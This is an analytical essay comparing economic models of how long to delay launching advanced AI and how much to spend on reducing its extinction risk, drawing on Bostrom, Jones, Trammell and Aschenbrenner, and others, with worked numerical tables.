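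### How long to wait

Suppose that launching today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and that safety research reduces this probability at a rate k, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). People die of other causes at a rate m. Suppose also that life after a successful launch is so much longer or better that life before it hardly counts. The planner then maximises the chance that someone alive today lives to see the launch and survives it:

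e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

When the launch risk has fallen to p, waiting a little longer removes risk at a rate k × p. It costs m × (1 − p), because some of the people who would have survived the launch die before it. The planner launches when the two are equal, which happens at a risk of

p* = m/(m + k).

Bostrom cites a minimalist model of this kind that Damon Binder published in 2021, in which m is the danger of extinction from other causes. Bostrom uses ordinary mortality for m instead. The table applies the rule to his mortality rate of 2.5% a year and an initial launch risk of 50%.

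| Safety progress, k | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 50% | none |
| 5% a year | 33% | 8 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9 years |
| 50% a year | 5% | 5 years |
| 100% a year | 2% | 3 years |

*Calculated from the rule above.*

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay, so its effect is not a sign result. As the rate of progress, k, increases, the best delay rises from zero to a little over nine years at a k of about 8%, then falls. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces risk too little to be worth the deaths during the delay. Very fast progress removes most of the risk early, so a long delay is unnecessary. In the condition for a safe direction, a higher k raises the gain from waiting in the early years but lowers it later, when less risk is left to remove.

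Three other claims hold throughout this simple model. A higher initial risk never shortens the wait, higher mortality never lengthens it, and faster safety progress never raises the risk at launch. The last claim resembles Jones's result about growth, which holds for the planner's consumption target but not for the number of years needed to reach it.

The rule also implies, uncomfortably, that the launch risk p* doesn't depend on the initial risk. If a breakthrough cuts today's risk from 80% to 50% and k stays at 10%, the planner launches about five years sooner, but still at a 20% risk.

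The choice of m matters more than anything else in the formula. A planner who cares about the survival of humanity, rather than when particular people die, would replace mortality with the chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1% a year and k is 10%, this planner waits 39 years and launches when the risk falls to 1%, while a planner who uses mortality waits nine years and launches at 20%. Both use the same equation and agree about how dangerous AI is, but they disagree about how much harm waiting does.

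### Life before launch, discounting and quality

Bostrom's fuller model counts the years that people live before launch. It also discounts later years at a rate ρ and lets a year of life after launch be q times as good as a year before it. With m₀ for mortality before launch and m₁ for mortality after it, the planner launches when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q) / (m₀ + ρ + k).

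If q is 1 and ρ is zero, this is almost the same as the simple rule, because his m₁ is close to zero. The next table gives the best delays for three versions of his model. Here, progress of 10% a year means the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Safety progress | 50% risk: longer life only | 50%: with 3% discounting | 50%: discounting, life twice as good | 80% risk: longer life only | 80%: with 3% discounting | 80%: discounting, life twice as good |
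|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | none | 29 | none | 14 | 76 | 27 |
| 5% a year | 9 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 15 |
| 10% a year | 9 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 11 |
| 50% a year | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% a year | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

*Best delay in years, calculated from the formulas in Bostrom's appendices.*

As safety progress gets faster, the delay rises and then falls in three of the six columns and only falls in the other three. The pattern depends on whether the initial risk is above the cutoff for a choice between launching now and never launching. That cutoff is 97% for longer life alone, 44% with discounting, and 72% with discounting and better life. If the risk is below the cutoff, a planner who expects no safety progress launches at once, so a little progress can create a reason to wait. If the risk is above it, a planner who expects no progress never launches,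 so any progress brings the launch closer.

This also produces an exception to the third sign result. If the initial risk is above the cutoff and safety research makes no progress, the planner never launches, and the chance that AI causes extinction is zero. If research then starts to make slow progress, the planner eventually launches at a risk just below the cutoff, so better safety research has made the chance of extinction very high.

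A better life after launch shortens the best delay, but the effect soon levels off. With 10% progress, 3% discounting and an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 11 years if life after launch is no better than today, 7 years if it is twice as good and 4 years if it is ten times as good. Even an infinitely good life would shorten the delay by only a few more months. When life after launch is good enough, the planner mainly wants to maximise the chance of reaching it, which can mean waiting.

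Bostrom finds that discounting can work in either direction. If AI only lengthens life, discounting delays the launch, because the extra centuries it puts at stake are far away and count for less. If AI makes life much better, discounting brings the launch forward, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. He says that the quality difference has to be "sufficiently large" for this, and his formula gives the exact size. Discounting brings the launch forward when

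q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k.

With safety progress of 10% a year, life after launch has to be only 23% better than today for a higher discount rate to shorten the wait. With progress of 1% a year, it has to be 3.4 times as good. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount rate, so for given values of the other inputs, raising the rate always changes the wait in the same direction. With 10% progress and a 50% initial risk, raising the rate from zero to 5% lengthens the wait from 9 to 12 years if life is no better after launch, and shortens it from 9 to 6 years if life is twice as good.

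Bostrom's curvature in the value of life-years makes the planner somewhat more cautious. With discounting, doubled quality and 10% progress, Bostrom reports that the planner launches once the risk has fallen from 50% to about 21%. Without the curvature, his formula gives 25%. He also tried a different form of curvature and got broadly similar delays, although it made the planner considerably more cautious when the prize was very large.

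The best delay differs from person to person. Under the simple rule, with 10% progress and a 50% initial risk, someone with 10 years left to live would launch at once, while someone with 60 years left would wait more than 12 years. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He doesn't quantify this effect, and it depends on who counts as worse off. On the "full cup" view, which he rejects, young people have the stronger claim, and giving them priority would lengthen the delay because they benefit from waiting.

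### A burst of safety progress

Bostrom acknowledges that a constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic. He expects moderate progress until researchers have an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study, followed by a short period of very fast progress and then a gradual slowdown. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Almost half the risk is gone after the first 16 months.

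Bostrom finds that if AGI were available today, the best pause would last about four months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Across his eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk, the planner pauses in 44 of 56 cases. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages of progress ends, at 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. So the tables support the claim that a planner should pause while safety research is going unusually well and launch when it slows down. They aren't evidence that the slowdown comes after months rather than decades, because Bostrom chose the lengths of the stages.

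In the same table, faster progress lengthens the pause in some cases and shortens it in others. Doubling the rate in the five-year stage from 5% to 10% lengthens the pause from 1.3 to 4.1 years when AGI is available today and the initial risk is 50%. Doubling both that rate and the rate of progress before AGI shortens the pause from 5.0 to 4.5 years when AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 95%.

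Bostrom advises getting to AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In his model, a planner who can speed up the work that leads to AGI does so in every scenario where the initial risk is 50% or less. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 80% or more, the planner doesn't speed up at all.

Even at an initial risk of 50%, the case for speed is fragile, because his calculation assumes that hurrying affects neither that risk nor the burst of safety progress afterwards. In his scenario where AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, if rushing raised the initial risk from 50% to a little over 55%, the planner would gain nothing by rushing under his preferred inputs. Critics of an AI race usually worry that people in a hurry build more dangerous systems, and the model leaves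 out this effect.

It is also unclear who would carry out the pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than most of the pauses in his tables once the initial risk reaches 50%. Longer pauses would require government action, and he lists many ways these pauses could go wrong, including by driving the work underground or into the military, or by becoming a permanent ban.

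### What his tables support

Two of Bostrom's directional results are very robust within his model. In all 56 cases, lower mortality before launch lengthens the best pause or leaves it unchanged, and higher mortality shortens it or leaves it unchanged. A higher initial risk does not shorten the best pause in any of his scenarios.

Bostrom's results give less support to his claim that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is in an intermediate range, which he describes as a robust pattern. The longest waits in his results come with the slowest progress. For an initial risk of 80% and progress of 0.1% a year, he reports a launch at a risk of 70.8%, which takes about 120 years to reach. By then, fewer than one in twenty of the people whose interests the model counts would still be alive. A long wait doesn't require a very high initial risk either.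 With 3% discounting and no improvement in quality, his formula gives a 29-year wait at an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year.

He also says that a sudden fall in ordinary mortality would lengthen the best pause, "but not dramatically so". That is fair when the initial risk is low. But with AGI available today and an initial risk of 80%, the pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if mortality before launch drops to the level he expects after it. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the pause is almost 34 years. So a planner who expects good medicine without superintelligence and thinks the danger is great should be prepared to wait for decades.

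### Existing people and consent

The calculations behind every delay in these tables leave out people who are not yet alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant generations matters enormously.

Readers have tested the model by letting people sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, and this small concession allows a much longer delay. With an initial risk of 50%, safety progress of 5% a year and no discounting, the selfish optimum is to launch after 9 years, at a risk of 32%. If people give up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy, about 77 of 774 years, they can wait 22 years and cut the risk to 16%. Life expectancy changes little near the optimum, so existing people lose comparatively little by waiting much longer. The direction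 of the effect is also robust, because a planner who puts more weight on humanity's survival never launches sooner, as long as waiting lowers the total chance of extinction.

Haggstrom also objects that the analysis measures wellbeing and largely ignores what people want. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would reject the question. His main demand is for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. He concedes that requiring unanimity would be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

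He overstates what the model implies when he complains that an immediate launch can be best even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. This is true only if people don't discount the future and safety research makes no progress. With progress of just 0.1% a year, the best delay is 17 years. In the version with discounting, better quality of life and curvature, a planner facing a 95% risk and no progress never launches.

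Bostrom has told readers who raised similar objections that he wouldn't defend concern only for existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more complicated one, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. Haggstrom anticipates this defence and is not satisfied by it, since Bostrom chose which half of the question to publish first. That seems a reasonable complaint about emphasis. It doesn't affect the mathematics, but it is a good reason to say whose interests the delays serve when quoting them.

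The basic model rules out endless delay, another worry among readers. Even a planner who recalculates every year launches when the risk reaches p*. That threshold stays the same from year to year, and the risk keeps getting closer to it. Real decision-makers might still procrastinate. Bostrom points out that if the people in power are never very old or very sick, each new group of leaders will have its own reasons to delay.

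### Pausing when the benefit is growth

Future generations count in Jones's models, and Houlden adds the option to pause to his version with ordinary growth. A pause lowers the annual hazard of running the AI later, and the drawback of waiting is delayed growth rather than deaths.

Houlden first considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% hazard, and a six-month pause that cuts the hazard by 5% or 10%. Depending on curvature and the discount rate, the effect of the pause on welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and originally concluded that pausing was worthwhile only with fast safety progress and either low curvature or a low discount rate. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had found local optima instead of global ones. With the new code, pausing is worthwhile in some cases where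 the original table showed no pause.

The table below repeats the exercise for γ = 2, with an effective discount rate of 2%.

| Rate at which the hazard falls during the pause | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | none |
| 5% a year | 9 years |
| 10% a year | 14 years |
| 20% a year | 11 years |
| 50% a year | 7 years |

*Calculated from Houlden's assumptions: 30% growth with AI, 2% without it, and an initial hazard of 1% a year.*

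As safety progress gets faster, the best pause again lengthens and then shortens, even though this model differs from Bostrom's in the benefit of AI, the loss from waiting and the kind of risk. The reversal is therefore much less likely to be a quirk of Bostrom's equations. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% also shortens the pause, from 14 years to about two and a half. Bostrom finds the same effect when AI makes life better, and the match is expected because the whole benefit of AI in this model is a higher standard of living.

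### Tests that can change the plan

In all these models the planner knows how dangerous the AI is and how fast it is becoming safer. Bostrom relaxes this by letting the initial risk take any of seven values from 1% to 99%, each equally likely. The planner runs a test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a risk of 30% at that moment fails the test 30% of the time, so the tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The planner now adjusts the launch date in response to the results instead of fixing it in advance, launching earlier if the system passes and later if it fails.

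Testing raises expected welfare in all eight scenarios that Bostrom reports, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Its effect on timing varies, lengthening the average wait in four scenarios by up to 1.9 years and shortening it in the other four by up to 2.1 years. In two scenarios it slightly raises the average risk at launch, because the planner stops waiting after good results. The direction of the welfare effect is robust because a planner can always ignore free information, so having it can't make the best plan worse. As Bostrom notes, the value of testing also depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

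### Learning with time or learning from use

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how quickly to adopt a new technology when its harms are uncertain. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt the technology gradually, and that faster technical growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that learning about harms can be a reason to adopt AI faster.

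In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at first whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the harm becomes apparent at an unpredictable time, and some of the industries using the technology by then can't switch back. As time passes without any sign of harm, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

A simple example gives both of their results. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being harmful and, if it is harmful, a 10% chance each year that the harm is discovered. After ten years without such a discovery, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to 27%. An industry should adopt the technology when the yearly gain exceeds the chance of discovering harm that year multiplied by the lasting loss from having already adopted it. If the gain grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 5%, an industry whose expected yearly loss is half its gain should adopt immediately.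 It should wait 8 years if the loss equals the gain, and 17 years if the loss is twice the gain. Adoption is gradual because industries differ in how much they could lose.

The effect of faster growth depends on whether the harm grows along with the technology.

| Growth of the technology's benefits | Wait if the harm grows with them | Wait if the harm stays the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 17 years | 9 years |
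| 3% a year | 22 years | 8 years |
| 4% a year | 29 years | 7 years |

*Calculated for an industry whose expected yearly loss starts at twice its yearly gain.*

If the harm grows along with the benefits, faster growth makes the lasting loss much larger compared with this year's gain, so the industry should wait longer. But the benefits outgrow a harm of fixed size, and faster growth is then a reason to start sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman's surprising result, that faster growth can justify waiting longer, therefore requires harms that are large, partly irreversible and proportional to what the technology can do. This seems plausible for AI, since a more capable system can do more damage when someone misuses it.

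Gans changes a different assumption, about how people learn of harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the harm over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so the planner can learn by waiting. Gans supposes that people discover harms by using AI in the real world, so they learn nothing by waiting. In the example above, an industry that should wait 17 years under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption would, under Gans's, learn nothing in those years and never start.

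Starting small may solve this problem. Suppose the industry uses the technology for 5% of its work until it is confident enough to expand, and this trial reveals harms as quickly as full use would. With 2% growth, the trial's expected value is about 7 times the first year's gain from full use, compared with −5 times that gain for adopting fully at once and zero for never adopting. Early use is then better than waiting, as Gans finds, and his case is stronger if people can reverse the adoption when something goes wrong.

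This calculation assumes that a small trial is informative and causes only small harm. If 5% of full use reveals harms at 5% of the speed, the industry would need almost 350 years to become confident enough to expand. If a trial on 5% of the work could do as much damage as full adoption, its expected value would fall from 7 to about −15, which is worse than adopting everything at once.

Both conditions are plausible for biased lending software or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and Gans's argument for early use is good in those cases. The second condition fails for extinction, because a single uncontained system might be enough to cause it, and nobody would be left to learn from the result. Early use can still reveal warning signs of such a catastrophe, provided weaker systems fail in similar ways and do less damage.

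## Whether faster growth raises or lowers total risk

Most of the models so far treat a world without dangerous AI as safe from extinction. But nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens already exist, so a society that stopped advancing technologically would still face risks, and one that moved past today's technology sooner would face them for less time. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) argued that faster growth raises the danger at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced the model behind this claim with a new one in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024, latest version January 2026).

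### Adding up the risk at each level of technology

If technology passes through a series of levels, the total hazard is

total hazard = sum of (state hazard per year × years spent) over all levels + sum of the transition hazards of all steps.

Going faster shrinks the first sum and leaves the second unchanged, provided that each step is equally dangerous at any speed.

Suppose today's technology has a hazard of 0.1% a year, the second level 0.4%, the third 0.1%, and the fourth is safe. Society spends 30 years at each dangerous level, and each of the three transitions between levels adds a hazard of 2%. The state hazards sum to 18% and the transition hazards to 6%, so the total is 24%, or a 21% chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the state hazards sum to 9% and the transition hazards stay at 6%, so the total is 15%, or a 14% chance.

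People living through the faster path would face more risk, though, because they would reach the 0.4% level after 15 years. Their risk over the first 30 years would be 9% instead of 3%. If society stopped at today's level forever, it would face only 0.1% a year, but after 240 years this would add up to more than the total risk from completing the path at the current pace. A planner who looked only a century ahead would therefore prefer to stop.

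Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this argument. If better technology never brings the yearly hazard close to zero, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast technology advances. If better technology does bring it close to zero, advancing faster along the same path lowers total risk. To show why stopping isn't safe, they imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

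The argument does not require an estimate of any hazard, but it assumes that a safe level exists and that everything relevant to safety speeds up together.

### Why the danger might rise and then fall

Carl Sagan popularised the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", a temporary period in which it can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how not to. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people mostly assert this idea without a strong defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the idea, modelled on the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

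In their model, technology of level A allows consumption of up to A. The planner chooses what fraction x of this people actually consume, and gives up the rest through safety spending or bans on risky products. The hazard is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β,

where α measures how fast technology raises the danger and β how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces it. Giving up another 1% of consumption costs 1% of C × u′(C), where C is consumption, and cuts the hazard by about β%. If V is the value of humanity's future, the planner makes sacrifices until

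C × u′(C) = β × δ × V.

When people are poor, they value extra consumption more than the small reduction in risk they would get by giving it up, so the planner sacrifices no consumption and the hazard grows with technology. As people get richer, V rises and extra consumption becomes less valuable, until it is worth giving some up for safety. From then on, the hazard equals C × u′(C)/(βV). With γ above 1, the numerator shrinks as consumption grows while V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard falls towards zero.

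Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 2% growth, a 2% discount rate, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year, and it peaks in about 25 years at just under 0.2%. Humanity's chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is about 65%. The time of perils is long because in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve, so roughly nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

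A ten-year leap forward in technology raises today's hazard from about 0.10% to 0.12%, but it also raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points. Total risk therefore falls slightly, which is consistent with the general argument. If the source of the leap added a one-time risk of more than about 1.1%, total risk would rise instead. Even a leap straight to perfect safety would not justify an added risk above 35%, because that is the total risk without the leap. These break-even figures matter for AI because it might bring both the leap and the added risk.

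### Steps that are more dangerous when taken quickly

In the example, each step has the same 2% hazard at any speed. But if people in a hurry skip tests, each step becomes more dangerous as growth speeds up. This can be modeled by making the yearly transition hazard proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. With ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time each step takes, so the hazard per step stays the same. Doubling the speed doubles the hazard per step with ζ = 2 and quadruples it with ζ = 3.

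| ζ | Total risk at today's speed | Total risk at double speed | Speed with the lowest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 14% | no limit |
| 2 | 21% | 19% | 1.7 times today's |
| 3 | 21% | 28% | 1.1 times today's |
| 5 | 21% | 65% | 0.9 times today's |

Write S for the sum of the state hazards and K for the sum of the transition hazards, both at today's speed. Going slightly faster lowers the total only if

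S/K > ζ − 1.

In the example, S/K is 3, so slightly faster growth lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 4. If the state hazards summed to 3% instead of 18%, it would lower risk only if ζ were below 1.5. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI. Gan assumes an even split between the two kinds of hazard when calibrating a pacing model, and with that split the threshold is ζ = 2.

In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, concludes that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe. This doesn't follow, because the safest rate can be positive but still below today's, as in the last row of the table.

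Faster progress can lower total risk if a planner responds to the danger. It raises the yearly hazard, which makes safety spending more worthwhile. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once such spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2, this limit is 3 at γ = 2 and 2 at γ = 3. The limit falls as γ, the curvature of utility, rises because consumption cuts become painful more quickly, so the planner responds less to the extra danger. Before safety spending begins, the limit is 1.

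These limits are probably too generous because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, their equation lets one safety effort protect against every experiment under way. That is realistic for monitoring wastewater to catch a new disease early, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory must buy. AI safety work includes both kinds, since a general method for inspecting models can cover many systems, while testing has to be repeated for each new one.

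### Safety that improves with the calendar

Some protections take time however advanced technology is. Governments need years to negotiate treaties, and some failures appear only after long use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an extreme example, in which the hazard grows with technology but safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year and is

δ = 1% × A/(1 + t)², with A = (1 + t)^k,

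where t is time in years and k sets how fast technology grows. The total hazard is 1%/(1 − k). Without growth (k = 0), the total is 1%. It is 2% with k = 0.5 and 10% with k = 0.9, and with k at 1 or above a catastrophe is certain. Faster growth is always more dangerous here, because it brings powerful technology before the protections are ready.

Most safety progress probably depends on both time and technology. In the example with four levels, suppose that every hazard also falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of technology. Doubling the speed then lowers total risk if this annual decline is below about 2.5%, and raises it if the decline is larger. With a 5% decline, total risk is 3.5% at today's speed and 4.8% at double speed. Waiting can be so valuable in Bostrom's model because safety progress there depends only on time.

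Defenders of the 2020 paper answered this objection by arguing that slower growth would also slow safety research. Their reply works when better technology helps safety research and work on unsafe AI equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has argued that it helps work on unsafe AI more, because that work is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If he is right, general growth speeds up work on unsafe AI more than safety research, even without a fixed schedule.

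### Policy that arrives late

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model adjusts safety policy immediately. Governments usually take years, and when growth is fast, technology advances in that time well beyond what the existing rules were written to cover. With continuous compounding, ten years of growth at 2% raises the technology level by 22%, while ten years at 30% multiplies it by 20.

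The next table uses the inputs of their simulation but bases each year's policy on the technology of ten years earlier.

| Growth of technology | Total risk if policy responds at once | Total risk if policy is ten years late |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 32% | 38% |
| 10% a year | 7% | 20% |
| 20% a year | 4% | 27% |
| 30% a year | 2.5% | 44% |

*Calculated from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, with the value of the future fixed at its long-run ceiling. This simplification is why the first figure is 32% instead of 35%.*

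When policy responds at once, faster growth lowers total risk in every row. With a five-year delay, total risk is lowest when growth is about 19% a year. With a ten-year delay, it is lowest at about 9.5%, and growth above about 27% is more dangerous than growth of 2%. The finding that faster growth lowers risk is therefore fairly reliable for small changes around ordinary growth rates, but unreliable at Growiec and Prettner's 20–30%.

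Policy can also fail permanently. Growiec and Prettner point out that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. They add that an AI managing the economy might already have fixed values by the time anyone discovers that consumption raises extinction risk, and might then underestimate the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can cancel or reverse the benefit of speed, but they argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting. The table suggests that a delay of ordinary length is enough if growth is explosive.

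### When safety never catches up

For some parameter values, no policy prevents a catastrophe in the long run. If society held consumption constant and put every gain from technology into safety, the hazard would change in proportion to A^(α−β). When α ≥ β, even this policy would not lower the hazard, and only a collapse in consumption could.

A planner can also choose too little safety. If γ = 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which also puts a ceiling on utility.

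In these cases an eventual catastrophe is certain, so the speed of growth can change only when it happens. With γ = 0.5 and the other inputs of the simulation, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year, and humanity's life expectancy from then on is about 200 years. If technology stopped today, the hazard would stay at 0.1% a year and life expectancy would be about 1,000 years. Anyone who values those extra centuries has a reason to stop, even though total risk is the same.

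Growth that is too slow has a similar result. With γ = 1.5 and the other inputs unchanged, catastrophe would be certain even if technology grew with the fourth power of time, because the hazard would not fall quickly enough.

### How well the 2020 argument has held up

In Aschenbrenner's original model, the hazard rises with total consumption to the power ε and falls with total spending on safety to the power β. The main exception to the draft's optimism, stated in its abstract, is that it may be impossible to avert a catastrophe if the scale effect is large and research has rapidly diminishing returns.

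Critics who examined that paper, with help from Trammell, found that its conclusions depend heavily on ε, β and γ. A catastrophe is inevitable if ε is much larger than β, or if ε is somewhat larger and γ is small. They thought ε was unlikely to be smaller than β and could plausibly be either moderately or very much larger. They also doubted that the exponents stay constant, since society might switch to safer products or invent much better protections. They advised moving only slightly towards the paper's claims about long-run survival and growth.

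They considered some weaker conclusions robust. Richer people should want to spend more on protecting their future. A simple model can produce a time of perils without a long list of guesses about future inventions. Adjusting safety spending over time, instead of keeping it at a fixed share, can make a real difference to risk. And if growth is inevitable and always affects risk in the same direction, people who don't know that direction might as well speed it up, because if growth always raises risk, a catastrophe is certain anyway. This last claim fails when the direction can change, as it does in the table on late policy.

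The later versions answer several of the critics' objections. The new model no longer needs a growing population to sustain growth, as the 2020 model did. The hazard now depends on the level of technology as well as on consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also prove results that don't rely on particular exponents. They think the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one.

The critics also saw two other objections to the original claim as weak, namely that danger might come from the speed of progress instead of its level and that safety might need time to catch up. Later work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) gives these objections more support. It finds that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and its fixed-schedule example shows that acceleration can make a catastrophe certain.

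The newer model still assumes a single wise planner. One reader of the 2020 paper objected that this assumption would predict a world without nuclear arsenals, since no planner for all humanity would build them. Trammell replied that people's neglect of future generations matters more than their failure to cooperate. The newer model partly supports him, because its planner can discount the future heavily and still make the world safer as it gets richer. However, the model doesn't include rivals who take risks to stay ahead of each other.

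### Why Jones's planner slows down

Jones reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2016, although his planner also values safety more as people get richer. In what he called his Russian roulette model, each new technology carries a small chance of killing everyone, and a society that stops inventing is perfectly safe. If a 1% advance in technology carries a risk of π%, the planner stops when

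v(c) = 1/π.

This is the stopping rule of his first AI model, with the hazard λ equal to π × g, so higher curvature again makes the planner stop earlier. The speed of the advance does not affect the total risk of reaching a given level, because all of that risk is transition risk.

The two approaches give more similar results for consumption. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Jones and Aschenbrenner both let inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology, and in both cases societies shift towards safety over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology keeps growing at 2% a year, but consumption growth eventually slows to 0.8%, or to 0.5% with γ = 3. Higher curvature slows consumption growth in both models, but it stops technological growth only in the roulette model.

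The difference comes from the danger of standing still. Consider again a society at the ceiling of utility, which cares only about survival. Its present technology has a state hazard s, and one further step would make it safe but carries a one-time risk k. Stopping is worth 1/(D + s) years at the ceiling, where D is the effective discount rate, and taking the step is worth (1 − k)/D. The planner takes it if

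k < s/(D + s).

| State hazard of standing still | Highest acceptable risk, D = 2% | Highest acceptable risk, D = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% a year | 5% | 15% |
| 1% a year | 33% | 65% |

The first row is Jones's case, in which a society that cares only about survival never takes the step. In the other rows, the same society accepts a substantial risk to become safer, and accepts more when it cares more about the future. These figures assume that the step eliminates the state hazard. If half of it remained, the highest acceptable risk with s = 1% and D = 2% would fall from 33% to 17%.

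## How much to spend on reducing the risk

In his 2025 spending paper, Jones studies how much a government should spend on AI safety in the next few years, a question that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model leaves open. He assumes that society will develop AI anyway and will face a single risk of extinction after about ten years. The planner chooses only what share of GDP to spend on lowering that risk in the meantime.

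### The spending rule

Let s be the share of GDP that the planner spends on safety each year. The risk of extinction is then

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−as).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. Jones calculates a from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. If the period lasts T years, a = −T × log(1 − ξ). In his baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and the period is ten years, so a is 6.9.

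Spending slightly more costs the planner some consumption and buys a slightly higher chance that everyone goes on living. At the best s the two are worth the same, which gives

e^(as) = a × W × (1 − s)^γ.

W, the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk, is measured in years of GDP and equals φδ₀ times the value of a remaining life. Jones starts from $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. He subtracts a quarter, because a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the risk arrives, and discounts the rest at 1% a year. That leaves about 122 years. Since φδ₀ is 0.5%, W is 0.5% × 122, or 0.61 years of GDP.

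The left side of the rule rises with s and the right side falls. When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is aW, so the planner spends nothing if

a × W < 1,

that is, if effectiveness times willingness to pay is below one. Jones replaces a with the simpler ξT and gets 5 × 0.6 = 3 for his baseline. The exact figure is 4.2. Either way the planner spends, and the solution is 15.8% of GDP a year.

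Jones presented the same calibration and results in August 2025. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the version in a University of Chicago Press volume, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but he places the risk within "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade.

### Changing one input at a time

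| Change from the baseline | Spending, share of GDP a year | Removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 76% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 87% |
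| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 44% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 75% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 44% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 87% |

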